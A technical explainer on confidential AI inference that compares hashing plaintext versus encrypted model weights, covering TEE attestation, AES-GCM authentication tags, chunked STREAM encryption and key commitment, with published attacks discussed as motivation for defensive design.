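# Hashing plaintext versus encrypted model weights in confidential inference

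## The parties, the encrypted file and the two digests

Confidential inference uses a trained AI model to produce answers on a machine whose operator can read neither the model nor the prompts sent to it. The model is mostly its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and they are what makes a private model valuable to its company. The weights are sent and stored as ciphertext (encrypted data). Software decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of memory and computation that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

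In confidential inference, someone has to record which model weights may run. They usually do this with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. For an encrypted model, they can hash either the ciphertext or the decrypted weights. Re-encrypting the model with a new key changes the ciphertext hash but not the hash of the decrypted weights. The two hashes also reveal different information to an outsider who obtains them.

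### Who wants what

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner holds the weights and wants to keep them and the model's architecture secret from everyone else. The operator runs the host machine, storage and network, and wants to sell that service while assuring the others that it cannot see their data. The customer sends prompts and wants the prompts and answers kept private.

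Before handing over a decryption key, the owner wants proof that the program requesting it is one the owner has approved and that it does not copy the weights elsewhere. The customer wants proof of which program will read the prompts and which model will answer them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential inference, explains that when traffic is heavy, a provider can substitute a quantized model (one with its weights rounded to fewer bits) or shorten the context window, and the customer has no direct way to tell.

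One company can hold two of these roles. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture in which a model vendor ships its encrypted model to machines that the customer controls, so the customer is also the operator. That company must not see the weights it hosts, but it still has a fair claim to know which model it is paying for.

The operator is untrusted in this threat model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the storage buckets that hold the encrypted weights. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) write that such an attacker may replace files, replay old attestation evidence, or steer a secret towards the wrong endpoint. The attacker may therefore have replaced any part of the ciphertext before it reaches the TEE.

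Some attacks lie outside this model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes side channels, physical attack, a malicious software image from the model provider, and a compromised administrator of the key service. The operator can also switch the machine off. The exclusion of physical attack looks weakest today. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracts the hardware's signing keys by tapping the memory bus with equipment that costs under a thousand dollars. An operator with such a key can forge the evidence that everyone else relies on, whichever hash is used. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic said that its own design would rely on its compute providers for physical security for the time being.

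### From the owner's storage to GPU memory

The owner generates a data key, a random symmetric key (one key both encrypts and decrypts), and encrypts the weights with it. Li and colleagues use AES-256-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which also lets the receiver reject altered ciphertext. The owner then normally encrypts the data key under a second key, the wrapping key, which stays in a key management service. This is called envelope encryption. The service handles only a few dozen bytes, however large the model, and the owner can replace the wrapping key without changing the encrypted weights. Replacing the data key requires encrypting the whole model again.

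The ciphertext now goes to storage that the operator controls. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, it can be stored in the confidential virtual machine's image, on a mounted disk, or on a server from which the machine fetches it after boot. Theft is still a small risk, since a thief could keep the file and decrypt it later if the key leaks or the cipher is broken.

Next the operator starts the TEE and the loader, the program that will fetch, decrypt and check the weights. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed report of the software that the TEE started with. The key broker, the service that controls access to the data key, compares this report with the owner's release policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a flow in which a verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The TEE must return evidence about the CPU, GPU and guest software,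 and this evidence must be tied to the nonce so that nobody can replay an old report. If the evidence passes, the broker sends the data key to the TEE over a protected channel.

The loader then decrypts the weights in the TEE's memory. Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove this step by making it possible to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that it is not mature enough for inference at scale.

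The weights finally move to the GPU, a separate chip. In one common arrangement, the program in the CPU's TEE re-encrypts the weights under a key it shares with the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them inside its own protected memory. An ACM Queue article on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs describes the H100 as relying on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU in this way. The plaintext is therefore temporarily in CPU memory, where a loader can conveniently hash it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the GPU can obtain the key. In that design, the CPU program passes along bytes it cannot read, and only code on the GPU could hash the decrypted weights.

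### What a hash guarantees

A hash function H takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output.

- *Preimage resistance*: given a value h, nobody can feasibly find an input x with H(x) = h. For an ideal 256-bit hash, this takes on the order of 2^256 attempts.
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find two different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y). This is easier for the attacker, who may choose both inputs, and takes about 2^128 attempts.

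A digest, the output of the hash, can reliably identify a set of weights only if the hash is collision-resistant. Otherwise, an owner could construct two sets of weights with the same digest, show an auditor the first and serve the second. Preimage resistance keeps someone who sees the digest from recovering the weights, but only if the weights are hard to guess, because anyone with a candidate file can hash it and compare the digests. Imamura likewise says that secret files whose digests are published must contain enough unpredictable content to defeat brute-force guessing.

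A customer who receives the digest of a private model can use it to check that today's model is the same as yesterday's, but not whether the model is good, safe or free of backdoors. To address this, Imamura proposes running audits inside a second TEE and tying their results to the digest.

### Why the launch measurement misses the weights

A measurement is a hash that the hardware records and includes in the attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines it as a hash of the TEE's initial code and configuration. To check an attestation, a verifier validates the manufacturer's signature, compares the measurement with an approved value, and confirms that the nonce is fresh. Li and colleagues tested the comparison on real Intel hardware with a modified program that kept reporting its old name and with altered boot parameters. The verifiers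 rejected both before releasing any secret. Their experiments also show that a valid signature is not enough for acceptance. The cloud platform reported its security components as out of date, and the researchers had to write an explicit exception into their policy to accept it.

The launch measurement usually misses the weights because it covers only the machine's initial state. As Tinfoil puts it, "attestation measures launch state, not runtime state." A loader usually reads the weights from disk after the machine has booted, when the hardware has already taken the measurement. Approving the loader also does little to narrow down which weights are running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the loader to be generic and free of secrets, because anyone can take its image apart, and they expect one loader to serve many models. Two TEEs can therefore present identical measurements while one runs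 a private checkpoint and the other runs a model that its operator downloaded.

An owner can put the weights inside the measured image so that the image's measurement covers them, but every model then needs a new image and a new approved measurement. Tinfoil prefers to keep one image. Its *attestation architecture* pins only the expected digest of the weights in a measured configuration file, together with code that makes the enclave refuse any volume of weights that does not match.

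Other designs reverse this order. The loader hashes whatever it has loaded and adds the digest to the attestation evidence. Imamura sketches this for a proprietary model behind an open-source server. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the system hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that digest for every later answer. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the TEE compares the hash of the loaded model with the value from earlier attestations and aborts if they differ.

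A malicious loader could report any digest, so a verifier has reason to believe the digest only after checking the loader's measurement against the approved one.

### One checkpoint, two keys

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a public model by training its published weights further on the company's own data. The result is a private checkpoint, a 128 GiB file of weights. The company splits the file into 4 MiB chunks so that a loader can decrypt and check it one chunk at a time, which gives 128 × 1,024 / 4 = 32,768 chunks.

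Two customers, A and B, want to use the model, each on a different operator's machines. The company does not want a leaked key at one site to expose the file at the other, so it encrypts the checkpoint twice, under data key K1 for customer A and under data key K2 for customer B. Write W for the decrypted weights, and C1 and C2 for the two encrypted files. Because the keys differ, C1 and C2 look like unrelated random data, and their hashes differ too. There are three digests in play:

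- the plaintext digest H(W), which is the same for both customers;
- the ciphertext digest H(C1), which belongs to customer A's file;
- the ciphertext digest H(C2), which belongs to customer B's file.

If the company encrypts W under K1 again, using fresh random values as good practice demands, the ciphertext and its digest change but H(W) stays the same.

H(W) stays the same only if everyone hashes the same bytes. Saving the same numbers in a different file format, or with the tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) in a different order, gives a different H(W). Tinfoil's packaging tool, *modelwrap* (2026), builds a disk image from a model. It runs inside a container with pinned software versions because the bytes of the image would otherwise depend on the versions the user had installed.

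The chunks allow two ways to calculate a digest. The first is to hash the whole file from start to end, so the loader can check the digest only after the last byte. The second is a Merkle tree, which hashes every chunk, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats until a single root hash remains. With 32,768 (2^15) chunks and groups of two, the loader can check any one chunk against the root using 15 other hashes, or 480 bytes. The root is also a 32-byte digest of the whole model, but it differs from the plain hash, so a policy has to specify the method as well as the value.

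### Four policies and two places to apply them

The company can write its rule for customer A in four ways, and the table lists each one beside the matching rule for customer B.

| What the policy names | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| The key only | K1 | K2 |
| The ciphertext digest | K1, H(C1) | K2, H(C2) |
| The plaintext digest | K1, H(W) | K2, H(W) |
| Both digests | K1, H(C1), H(W) | K2, H(C2), H(W) |

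Under the key-only policy, the loader accepts whatever decrypts correctly under K1. NVIDIA's published flow is close to this. Its listed release conditions are an approved image, approved hardware and approved policy state, with no digest of the weights. Tinfoil's tool uses a plaintext digest, identifying an encrypted private model by the root hash of the unencrypted image. The system by Li and colleagues, whose private part is a small add-on to a public model, also uses a plaintext digest. It sends the digest with the encrypted package for the service to check after decryption.

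The key broker, which acts for the owner, applies the policy first. It has to decide whether to release the key before the TEE can decrypt anything, so no loader has yet been able to calculate H(W) from the encrypted file. The broker can check that the measured configuration pins the right digest and rely on the loader to enforce it. A ciphertext digest is easier to handle here because the loader can hash the encrypted file without the key.

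The customer also applies a policy before sending a prompt. By then the model is normally in memory, and the attestation can include the digest of what the loader decrypted. Customer A compares that digest with one the owner has published or sent. If it is H(W), customers A and B can also compare their digests and find that they are using the same model. If it is a ciphertext digest, A and B have different values and must rely on the owner's assurance that the two files contain the same weights.

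Li and colleagues deliberately separate the owner's decision to release the key from the customer's decision to send the prompt. The owner and the customer each open their own connection and check the attestation against their own policy before releasing their secret, and neither has to read the other's logs. A customer who finds the wrong digest cannot control the key, which the owner may have released hours earlier, and can only decline to send the prompt.

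## What an authentication tag proves about encrypted weights

Under a key-only policy, customer A's loader runs any file that decrypts correctly under K1. The encryption scheme determines what counts as correct. AES-GCM, which Li and colleagues use, attaches a short authentication tag to the ciphertext, and the loader rejects the file if the tag does not match. A matching tag is good evidence that the operator has not altered the weights, but it does not show which weights they are, since anyone who holds the key can encrypt a different model with valid tags.

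### Counter mode and how an operator can edit it

AES takes a key K and a 16-byte block and returns another 16-byte block, written E_K(block), which looks random to anyone without K. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) never passes the weights through AES directly. Instead, the owner picks a 12-byte nonce, attaches a 4-byte counter to it, and encrypts the nonce with counter 2, then with counter 3, and so on. The outputs form a keystream as long as the data. The owner combines the keystream with the weights by XOR, an operation that compares two bits and returns 1 if they differ:

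c_i = p_i XOR E_K(nonce, i + 1)

Here p_i is the i-th 16-byte block of the weights and c_i is the matching block of ciphertext. The loader recreates the keystream from K and XORs it with the ciphertext to recover the weights. GCM reserves counter 1 for the tag.

Counter mode hides the weights, but on its own it does not stop anyone from changing them. Dworkin (2007) defines GCM in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-38D. He warns that flipping a bit of counter-mode ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. For example, a weight of 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, has the bits 0 01111110 0000000. If the operator flips the first bit of its ciphertext, the loader decrypts the weight as −0.5. Flipping the second bit instead gives about 1.7 × 10^38.

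The operator can target these edits because the private checkpoint comes from a public model. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so the public file shows each private weight's likely sign and size and its approximate position. Anyone who knows the plaintext at some position can change it to any other value by XORing the difference between the two values into the ciphertext.

### How GCM calculates the tag

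The tag prevents these edits because it depends on every block of the ciphertext. To calculate it, the owner first encrypts a block of zeros, which gives a secret 16-byte value h = E_K(0) called the hash subkey. A function called GHASH then treats each 16-byte block as an element of a finite field with 2^128 elements, where addition is XOR and multiplication has its own rule. It uses the blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial in h:

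GHASH(AD, C) = x_1·h^m XOR x_2·h^(m−1) XOR … XOR x_m·h

The blocks x_1 to x_m are the associated data AD (unencrypted information that the tag also covers), then the ciphertext C, then one block that records the lengths of both. Finally, the owner masks the result with the encryption of J0, the block that consists of the nonce and counter 1:

T = GHASH(AD, C) XOR E_K(J0)

The loader recalculates the tag T, which is normally 16 bytes long, and compares it with the one in the file. GCM's decryption function returns the plaintext if the two match and an error otherwise.

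Suppose the operator changes some ciphertext blocks and leaves the nonce alone. The mask E_K(J0) stays the same, so the forgery succeeds only if the change in the polynomial equals the change in the tag. This is an equation in h of degree at most m, so at most m of the 2^128 possible values of h satisfy it, and the operator does not know h. A 4 MiB chunk has 2^18 blocks, so one attempt succeeds with probability of about 2^18 / 2^128 = 2^−110. Dworkin gives the same approximation, n/2^t for n blocks and a t-bit tag.

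The formula also shows why tag length matters. The 2007 standard allows tags as short as 4 bytes, with limits on how much data each may cover. On a 4 MiB chunk, a 4-byte tag would let through about one forgery in 16,000. Each success also leaks information about h, which makes the next forgery more likely to succeed. An attacker can also guess many tags for the same data, so Dworkin advises limiting failed attempts per key. A weight loader doesn't need short tags, because 16 bytes is negligible next to a chunk of several megabytes.

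This protection depends on the owner never reusing a nonce under the same key. If two ciphertexts share a nonce, their tags share a mask. XORing the tags cancels the mask and leaves an equation whose only unknown is h. An attacker who solves it can forge tags. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

When encrypting weights, a company is most likely to reuse nonces after a model update. If it encrypts versions 1 and 2 of the checkpoint under K1 and numbers the nonces from zero each time, an operator who kept both files can work out h. The operator also learns the XOR of the two versions, because the keystreams cancel. The company can avoid both problems by generating a new data key for every version.

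### Disk encryption without a tag

An owner may encrypt the whole disk that holds the weight file instead of encrypting the file itself. Disk encryption commonly uses AES-XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately and mixes in the block's position on the disk. The ciphertext is the same length as the plaintext, so each encrypted sector fits in the original sector's place but leaves no room for a tag.

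If the operator alters one block of XTS ciphertext, that block decrypts to 16 random bytes and the loader receives no error. In the example checkpoint, those bytes hold eight bfloat16 weights. About one random bfloat16 value in 256 is infinity or "not a number", so a scrambled block has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. Otherwise the model loads with eight finite but wrong weights, some possibly enormous. The operator can also copy an old ciphertext block back to its original position, where it decrypts to its old value.

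Some disk encryption uses plain counter mode without a tag, which is worse because the operator can choose the new values of the weights instead of only scrambling them. In either case, the loader needs a separate integrity check, such as the root hash that Tinfoil's packaging tool computes over the unencrypted image.

### Why a 128 GiB file needs chunks

One call to GCM can encrypt at most 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes less than 64 GiB. A longer message would make the 32-bit counter wrap around and repeat the keystream. Two full calls would leave 64 bytes of the example checkpoint unencrypted, so the company would need a third.

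Memory is a better reason for making the chunks much smaller. The loader should not use any plaintext until it has checked the tag, because the operator may have edited the data. With calls of nearly 64 GiB, the loader would have to hold that much data in the TEE before it could send the first weight to the GPU. If it instead passed data on as it arrived and checked the tag at the end, its file parser would already have processed any edits the operator had made.

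Dworkin notes that the tag check can come before decryption, since GHASH needs only the ciphertext. If a loader reads the file once to check it and again to decrypt it, the operator, who controls the storage, can change the file between the two reads. The loader must therefore keep the copy it checked in the TEE's memory and decrypt that copy.

With 4 MiB chunks, the loader needs to hold only 4 MiB of data before each check. Each of the 32,768 chunks has a 16-byte tag, so the tags total 512 KiB and add about 0.0004% to the file. Larger chunks would reduce this overhead but require the loader to hold more data before each check.

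| Chunk size | Number of chunks | Total size of tags | Chance that one forgery attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KiB | 2,097,152 | 32 MiB | about 2^−116 |
| 4 MiB | 32,768 | 512 KiB | about 2^−110 |
| 1 GiB | 128 | 2 KiB | about 2^−102 |

At any of these sizes, the tags take up little space and the chance of forgery is negligible, so the owner can choose whichever size loads fastest.

### Keeping the chunks in order

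Chunking creates a new weakness because each chunk is valid on its own. If the file stores a nonce next to each chunk, the operator can swap chunks 100 and 200 along with their nonces and tags, and both chunks still pass authentication. The operator can also cut off the end of the file, or insert a chunk from another file encrypted under the same key.

Hoang, Reyhanitabar, Rogaway and Vizár published a solution called STREAM in 2015. Each chunk's nonce contains a prefix shared by the whole file, the chunk's number, and a flag that is 1 for the last chunk and 0 for the others. A common layout uses 7 bytes for the prefix, 4 for the chunk number and 1 for the flag. The loader reads the prefix from the file once and builds each nonce itself from the chunk's position.

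If the operator swaps chunks 100 and 200, the loader uses the nonce for position 100 on a chunk that the owner encrypted for position 200, and the tag check fails. If the operator removes the last 1,000 chunks, the loader reaches the end of the file early and uses flag 1 on a chunk that the owner encrypted with flag 0, so the check fails again. It also fails if the operator adds chunks at the end, because the loader then uses flag 0 on the chunk that the owner encrypted with flag 1.

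The loader can decrypt chunks in any order because it can calculate each chunk's nonce directly. This lets several processes load different parts of the model at once. But a process that reads only its own part may not read the last chunk, so the loader has to make sure that at least one process checks it.

Files encrypted under the same key need different prefixes, or their nonces will repeat. NIST requires the chance of a repeated nonce to stay at or below 1 in 2^32. A prefix of seven random bytes has 2^56 possible values, so by the birthday calculation the chance of a repeat passes that limit after about 5,800 files. An owner can avoid counting files by using a new key for each one. Google's Tink library similarly derives a separate key for each encrypted stream from a random value stored with the stream.

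STREAM does not detect when the whole file is replaced. If the company encrypted last month's checkpoint under K1, with its own prefix and a proper last chunk, the operator can substitute it for the current one and every tag will pass. The company can prevent this by including a version label, such as "version 7", in the associated data of each chunk. A loader expecting version 7 would then get a tag failure on every chunk of version 6.

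The loader has to get the expected version from somewhere the operator cannot change, such as the measured configuration. If it reads the version label from the weights file, the operator can supply old weights with their old label and the check will still pass. Owners can also attach associated data to the encrypted data key, so that the key service will not unwrap the key for the wrong model.

### Why a tag cannot serve as a digest

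Dworkin defines the adversary in GCM as a party without access to the key or to the encryption function. That describes the operator, but in the example several others hold K1: the company's staff who encrypt the file, the key broker that releases the key, the loader that receives it, and anyone they leak it to. Any of them can encrypt another model under K1 and produce 32,768 valid tags. GCM uses the same key to create and check tags, so a valid tag doesn't identify which of them created it.

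Hashing 512 KiB of tags is much faster than hashing 128 GiB of ciphertext, and the tags depend on every byte. The resulting hash works as a fingerprint against the operator, who doesn't have the key, but not against someone who does, because that person can make a different model with exactly the same tags.

This is possible because GHASH is linear. Once h is known, each of the 128 output bits is the XOR of certain ciphertext bits. A key holder who wants to replace a chunk with altered weights and keep the same nonce and tag needs new ciphertext that satisfies 128 linear equations, one for each bit of the tag. They can leave about 150 bits free and solve for them with ordinary linear algebra. If the free bits are the last bits of 150 weights in the chunk, the correction changes each of those weights by less than 1%. Over the whole file, the corrections change fewer than 5 million of about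 69 billion weights.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has no such structure, so nobody can do the same to H(W). Dworkin says that GHASH is not, on its own, a cryptographic hash function, and approves it only within GCM.

Tags are therefore enough for the company as long as it is defending against the operator and its keys stay safe. If K1 leaks at customer A's site, the thief can encrypt a backdoored model under K1, and a cooperating operator can put it in storage. A loader with a key-only policy would run it. For customer A, tags can't prove which model is answering, since the company could encrypt a cheaper model under K1 at any time.

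### One ciphertext that is valid under two keys

Someone can deliberately construct a ciphertext that passes its tag check under more than one key. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, because a wrong key passes a 16-byte tag check with a probability of 2^−128. Bellare, Hoang and Wu, in *The Landscape of Committing Authenticated Encryption*, call the missing property *committing*, meaning that the ciphertext should be a commitment to the key, and possibly to all the other inputs to encryption.

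AES-GCM does not commit to its key, and the proof is short. Take two keys K and K′, with hash subkeys h and h′, and one nonce. The attacker needs a ciphertext whose tag is the same under both:

GHASH_h(C) XOR E_K(J0) = GHASH_h′(C) XOR E_K′(J0)

The attacker chose both keys, so they can calculate everything here except C. They fill in every ciphertext block except one, x, which leaves x·(h^e XOR h′^e) = a known value, where e is the power for the missing block. Dividing gives x, and they can then compute the common tag. Kryptos Logic's *Faster Poly1305 key multicollisions* (2021) explains that for GCM the same task with many keys reduces to polynomial interpolation, which is also fast.

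*Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) used this weakness to break Facebook Messenger's abuse reporting. Messenger encrypted image attachments with AES-GCM, and Facebook relied on the ciphertext to show which image a user had received. The researchers could construct one ciphertext that decrypted to an abusive image under one key and a harmless image under another. Facebook's servers treated the two images as duplicates, so the recipient's report included only the harmless one. Facebook later changed how its servers detect duplicates.

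Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart (2021), in *Partitioning Oracle Attacks*, used ciphertexts that are valid under many keys to guess passwords. The attacker sends such a ciphertext to a server and observes whether the server accepts it. The result reveals whether the real key is in the chosen set, so one message can rule out many passwords. This does not threaten the example checkpoint, because K1 and K2 are random 256-bit keys and no list of guesses could cover a useful share of the possible keys. The paper also shows that ChaCha20/Poly1305 and XSalsa20/Poly1305 allow ciphertexts that are valid under many keys, so replacing AES-GCM with either would not help.

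In 2022, Albertini and colleagues described further failures in key rotation, envelope encryption and Google's system for newspaper subscriptions. Envelope encryption is the closest of these to weight delivery. The company in the example encrypts its checkpoint twice, but it could save storage by encrypting it once and wrapping the data key separately for each recipient. An honest company would give every recipient the same data key.

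A dishonest party encrypting the weights could create a ciphertext that is valid under two keys, then give an auditor the audit key and a customer the serving key. Both would download the same file, compute the same ciphertext digest, and see every tag pass, but they would decrypt different data. The operator cannot do this, since constructing the file requires knowing both keys. The attack matters only to people who have reason to doubt the party that encrypted the weights.

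### Could both decryptions be working models?

The deception works only if both keys produce a model that loads and answers sensibly. At every position, the two decryptions differ by the XOR of two keystreams, and the attacker can influence this difference only by trying other keys and nonces. Wherever the audit key gives real weights, the serving key gives random bytes, so the two models must occupy separate parts of the file and each must ignore the other's part.

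The tags do not stop the attacker. Each chunk must pass authentication under both keys, which gives 128 linear equations per chunk, and the attacker can again solve them by adjusting the last bits of about 150 weights.

Size is a bigger obstacle. A 128 GiB checkpoint made up entirely of 16-bit weights has no room for a second model. To hide a copy quantized to 8 bits, the company would have to ship about 192 GiB, and anyone who knows the model's architecture could see that the file is 50% larger than it should be. A checkpoint in 32-bit numbers has more room, because the last 16 bits of each number change its value by less than 1%. The model would probably still work with random data in those bits, so they could in principle hold a second model.

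The file format determines whether the loader accepts the junk. A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format contains an 8-byte header length, a JSON header that lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position, and the tensor data, in that order. The format forbids gaps between tensors, which is meant to prevent files that are valid in two formats. This rule is weak protection here because the attacker can declare the junk as another tensor with an unused name, and only a loader that checks for unexpected names would reject the file.

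The header is much harder to get around, because both decryptions need a valid header in the same place. Ordinary JSON uses ASCII characters, whose top bit is always 0, so the two keystreams would have to match in the top bit of every byte where the headers overlap. A model with 500 tensors and about 100 bytes of description for each has a header of roughly 50,000 bytes, and no search over keys could find two keystreams that match in 50,000 top bits.

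This protection is a side effect of the file format and can disappear. A custom file that packs all its weights into one tensor might have a header of less than 100 bytes, which makes the search much easier. A packaging tool that leaves the header unencrypted removes the protection, because both recipients read the same valid header and their configuration files can point them to different tensors.

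PyTorch checkpoints written by `torch.save` are zip archives, which look much easier to abuse. A zip reader locates the entries using a record near the end of the file and ignores bytes that no entry refers to. That record can end with a comment of up to 65,535 arbitrary bytes. One archive's final record can therefore sit inside the other's comment, where it decrypts to random bytes that the reader skips.

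PyTorch's loader checks that the file starts with the 4-byte zip signature, so both decryptions must begin with those bytes. An attacker who can choose both keys needs two keystreams that agree on those 32 bits, which takes only about 2^16 tries by the birthday bound. In principle, then, a zip checkpoint with enough spare room could hold two working models. A loader can make this much harder by accepting only safetensors files with an encrypted header and exactly the tensor names and shapes that the architecture requires. Checking a plaintext digest defeats the attack, because the two decryptions have different digests.

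### Repairs, and the state of the standard

The owner can also fix the encryption, for example by putting 32 zero bytes at the start of the plaintext and having the loader check for them after decryption. Two keys would both pass only if their keystreams agreed on those 256 bits, and finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts. The long safetensors header happens to provide a similar check.

A cleaner method derives a commitment value along with the key. The AWS Encryption SDK, Amazon's library for encrypting data before storage, has done this by default since version 2.0 in 2020. It feeds the data key and a random message identifier into a key derivation function, which produces an encryption key and a separate 32-byte commitment string that the library stores in the file's header. When decrypting, the library derives the string again and stops if the two differ. To make a file that opens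 under two keys, someone would have to find a collision in the derivation function. One string covers the whole file, however many chunks it has, so this method adds only 32 bytes to the example checkpoint.

Cryptographers have also built the commitment into the encryption mode. Bellare and Hoang modified GCM so that the ciphertext commits to the key, or to the key, nonce, associated data and message together, without lengthening the ciphertext. A more general construction replaces the tag with a hash of the key, the nonce, the associated data and the original tag. This adds one short hash per chunk, regardless of the chunk's length.

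If the associated data carries a label such as a version number, key commitment alone would still let a key holder construct a chunk that passes as both "version 6" and "version 7". Preventing this takes a stronger property, which Menda, Len and colleagues call context commitment. It means that nobody should be able to find one ciphertext that decrypts under two different combinations of key, nonce and associated data. Their paper, *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks*, presents attacks on the older modes CCM, EAX and SIV, so moving from GCM to one of those does not provide context commitment.

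Even with these repairs, a tag can't serve as a digest. The hashed tag still depends on the message only through the original GCM tag, and a key holder can make two messages with the same GCM tag. Key commitment guarantees that a given ciphertext opens under only one key. To identify the model, a policy also needs a digest of the ciphertext or of the weights.

NIST has not yet added key commitment to its GCM standard, SP 800-38D. In March 2024, NIST decided to revise the standard to remove tags shorter than 96 bits, confirm that the way TLS 1.3 builds nonces is approved, clarify the guidance on nonces, and update the references. In January 2025, NIST asked in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments on the GCM and GMAC Block Cipher Modes* whether to add a version of GCM for a cipher with 256-bit blocks, a method for deriving a new key from each nonce, or both.

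NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 1, 2026) proposes the wider version under the name wGCM. The announcement came without a draft text and does not mention key commitment. The comment period closed on July 31. wGCM would replace GCM's 32-bit block counter with a 64-bit one, which would remove the reason for the 64 GiB limit. The example checkpoint would then fit in a single encryption call, but the company would still want to split it into chunks so that the loader could check each one before using it.

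*Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)* (Gueron, 2025) specifies a scheme that derives a fresh AES-GCM key from a 32-byte root key and a 24-byte random nonce, and can also provide key commitment. It is an internet draft that expires on March 16, 2026, not a finished standard. A company that encrypts weights under the current NIST text therefore has to add key commitment itself, for example by deriving a 32-byte string from the data key and storing it at the front of the file.

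## Naming the ciphertext digest in a policy

Once the company has put a key commitment at the front of customer A's file, it can add the file's ciphertext digest, H(C1), to the policy. The loader then accepts only that file, so someone who steals K1 can no longer get it to run a different model.

The digest also distinguishes files encrypted under the same key. In the *Attestable Audits* protocol, a TEE decrypts a model, quantizes it, and returns the smaller model encrypted under the key that protected the original. A policy that names only the key allows both versions, while one that also names a ciphertext digest lets the owner allow just one.

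In the example, C1 consists of a 39-byte header and 32,768 encrypted chunks. The header holds the 7-byte nonce prefix and the 32-byte commitment string, and each chunk ends with its 16-byte tag. The digest should cover all of this but not the wrapped data key, which the company may want to change without changing the digest.

### Why one file can hold only one set of weights

A ciphertext digest identifies a model only if the file can't decrypt to two different models. Bozhko, in *RFC 9771*, a reference document from the Internet Research Task Force, defines authenticated decryption as a deterministic operation on a key, a nonce, associated data and a ciphertext. It returns either one plaintext or a failure. A policy therefore determines the weights if it leaves no freedom in those inputs:

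1. H(C1) fixes the file. A second file with the same digest would require a SHA-256 collision. The nonce prefix is in the file, so the digest fixes the nonces too.
2. The policy names the algorithm and its settings, which are AES-256-GCM, 4 MiB chunks, 16-byte tags and the nonce layout. Otherwise two loaders could cut the same bytes into different chunks.
3. The commitment string fixes the key, since finding two keys with the same string would take another hash collision.
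4. The associated data can't change the weights. GCM's keystream depends only on the key and nonce, so a loader with the wrong version label rejects the file and never decrypts it to something else.

In *Key Committing AEADs*, Gueron builds the string in step 3 using only SHA-256. He hashes the main key with one public label to get the encryption key and with another to get the string. The string isn't secret, so a policy or audit record can use it as a name for K1.

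Without the string, the argument fails at step 3. A dishonest company could build a GCM file that decrypts under two keys, as the previous section described. Both keys would correspond to the same H(C1), so whoever hands out the key would choose the model.

Key commitment is enough here because H(C1) already covers the nonce prefix. Bellare and Hoang's *Efficient Schemes for Committing Authenticated Encryption* also defines a stronger property, commitment to every input. An owner would need that property if the prefix arrived in a separate, unhashed file, because a key holder could then look for two prefixes that make the same ciphertext decrypt to different weights under K1.

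Customers and auditors need the commitment because the key identifier they may see in the policy is only a label that the key service's administrator assigned. The company doesn't need it for its own protection, since it knows which key its broker releases.

Software that stores files in the cloud has had this weakness. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-14764* describes a flaw in Amazon's S3 Encryption Client for Go, a library that encrypts files before uploading them. The library could keep the wrapped data key in a separate "instruction file", where someone with write access to the storage could replace it and make the unchanged ciphertext decrypt to different data. Version 4.0 fixes the flaw. Miggo's *CVE-2025-14763* reports the same problem in the Java version and connects it to the attack by Dodis and colleagues on Facebook Messenger. The attacker needs a ciphertext built in advance to decrypt under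 both keys, but a check of the ciphertext digest would pass before and after the swap.

### Checks by people who hold no key

The ciphertext digest is practical for delivery because anyone who has the encrypted file can calculate H(C1). In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the model owner encrypts and signs the weights before publishing them as a container image, and the TEE may fetch the image and receive the key only after attestation. The registry that stores the image, the cache that copies it and the operator who downloads it can each check the ciphertext against the same 32-byte digest.

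If customer A's loader rejects the file, the operator can hash the local copy and look up the registry's digest to find where the bytes changed. One server core with SHA instructions hashes roughly 2 GB per second, so 128 GiB takes a little over a minute. With a plaintext digest, nobody outside the TEE could run this check without K1, which the operator must never have.

The digest also belongs in deployment records. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* has the model provider and software vendor record the encrypted model artifact, its storage location, its signatures, the key identifiers and the policy versions. H(C1) identifies the artifact's exact bytes, whereas a file name such as "model-v7.enc" can stay the same when someone overwrites the file.

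An auditor can also keep a copy of C1 without being able to read it. If a dispute arises a year later over what customer A's machines were running, the company can give K1 to the auditor, or to a TEE that the auditor trusts. The auditor checks the archived file against the H(C1) in the old attestation records, and then the auditor or the TEE decrypts it. Because of the key commitment, the company can't supply a different key that decrypts the file to a more flattering model. It can still refuse to supply the key or claim to have lost it.

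The loader doesn't need a key to check the ciphertext digest either, so it can stop before requesting K1 if the operator has supplied last month's file or a damaged download.

### Where the check has to run

The operator may hash the file on the host, find that the digest matches H(C1), and tell the loader to go ahead. The loader then reads the file from the operator's disk, perhaps minutes later. Nothing prevents the operator from replacing the file in between. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

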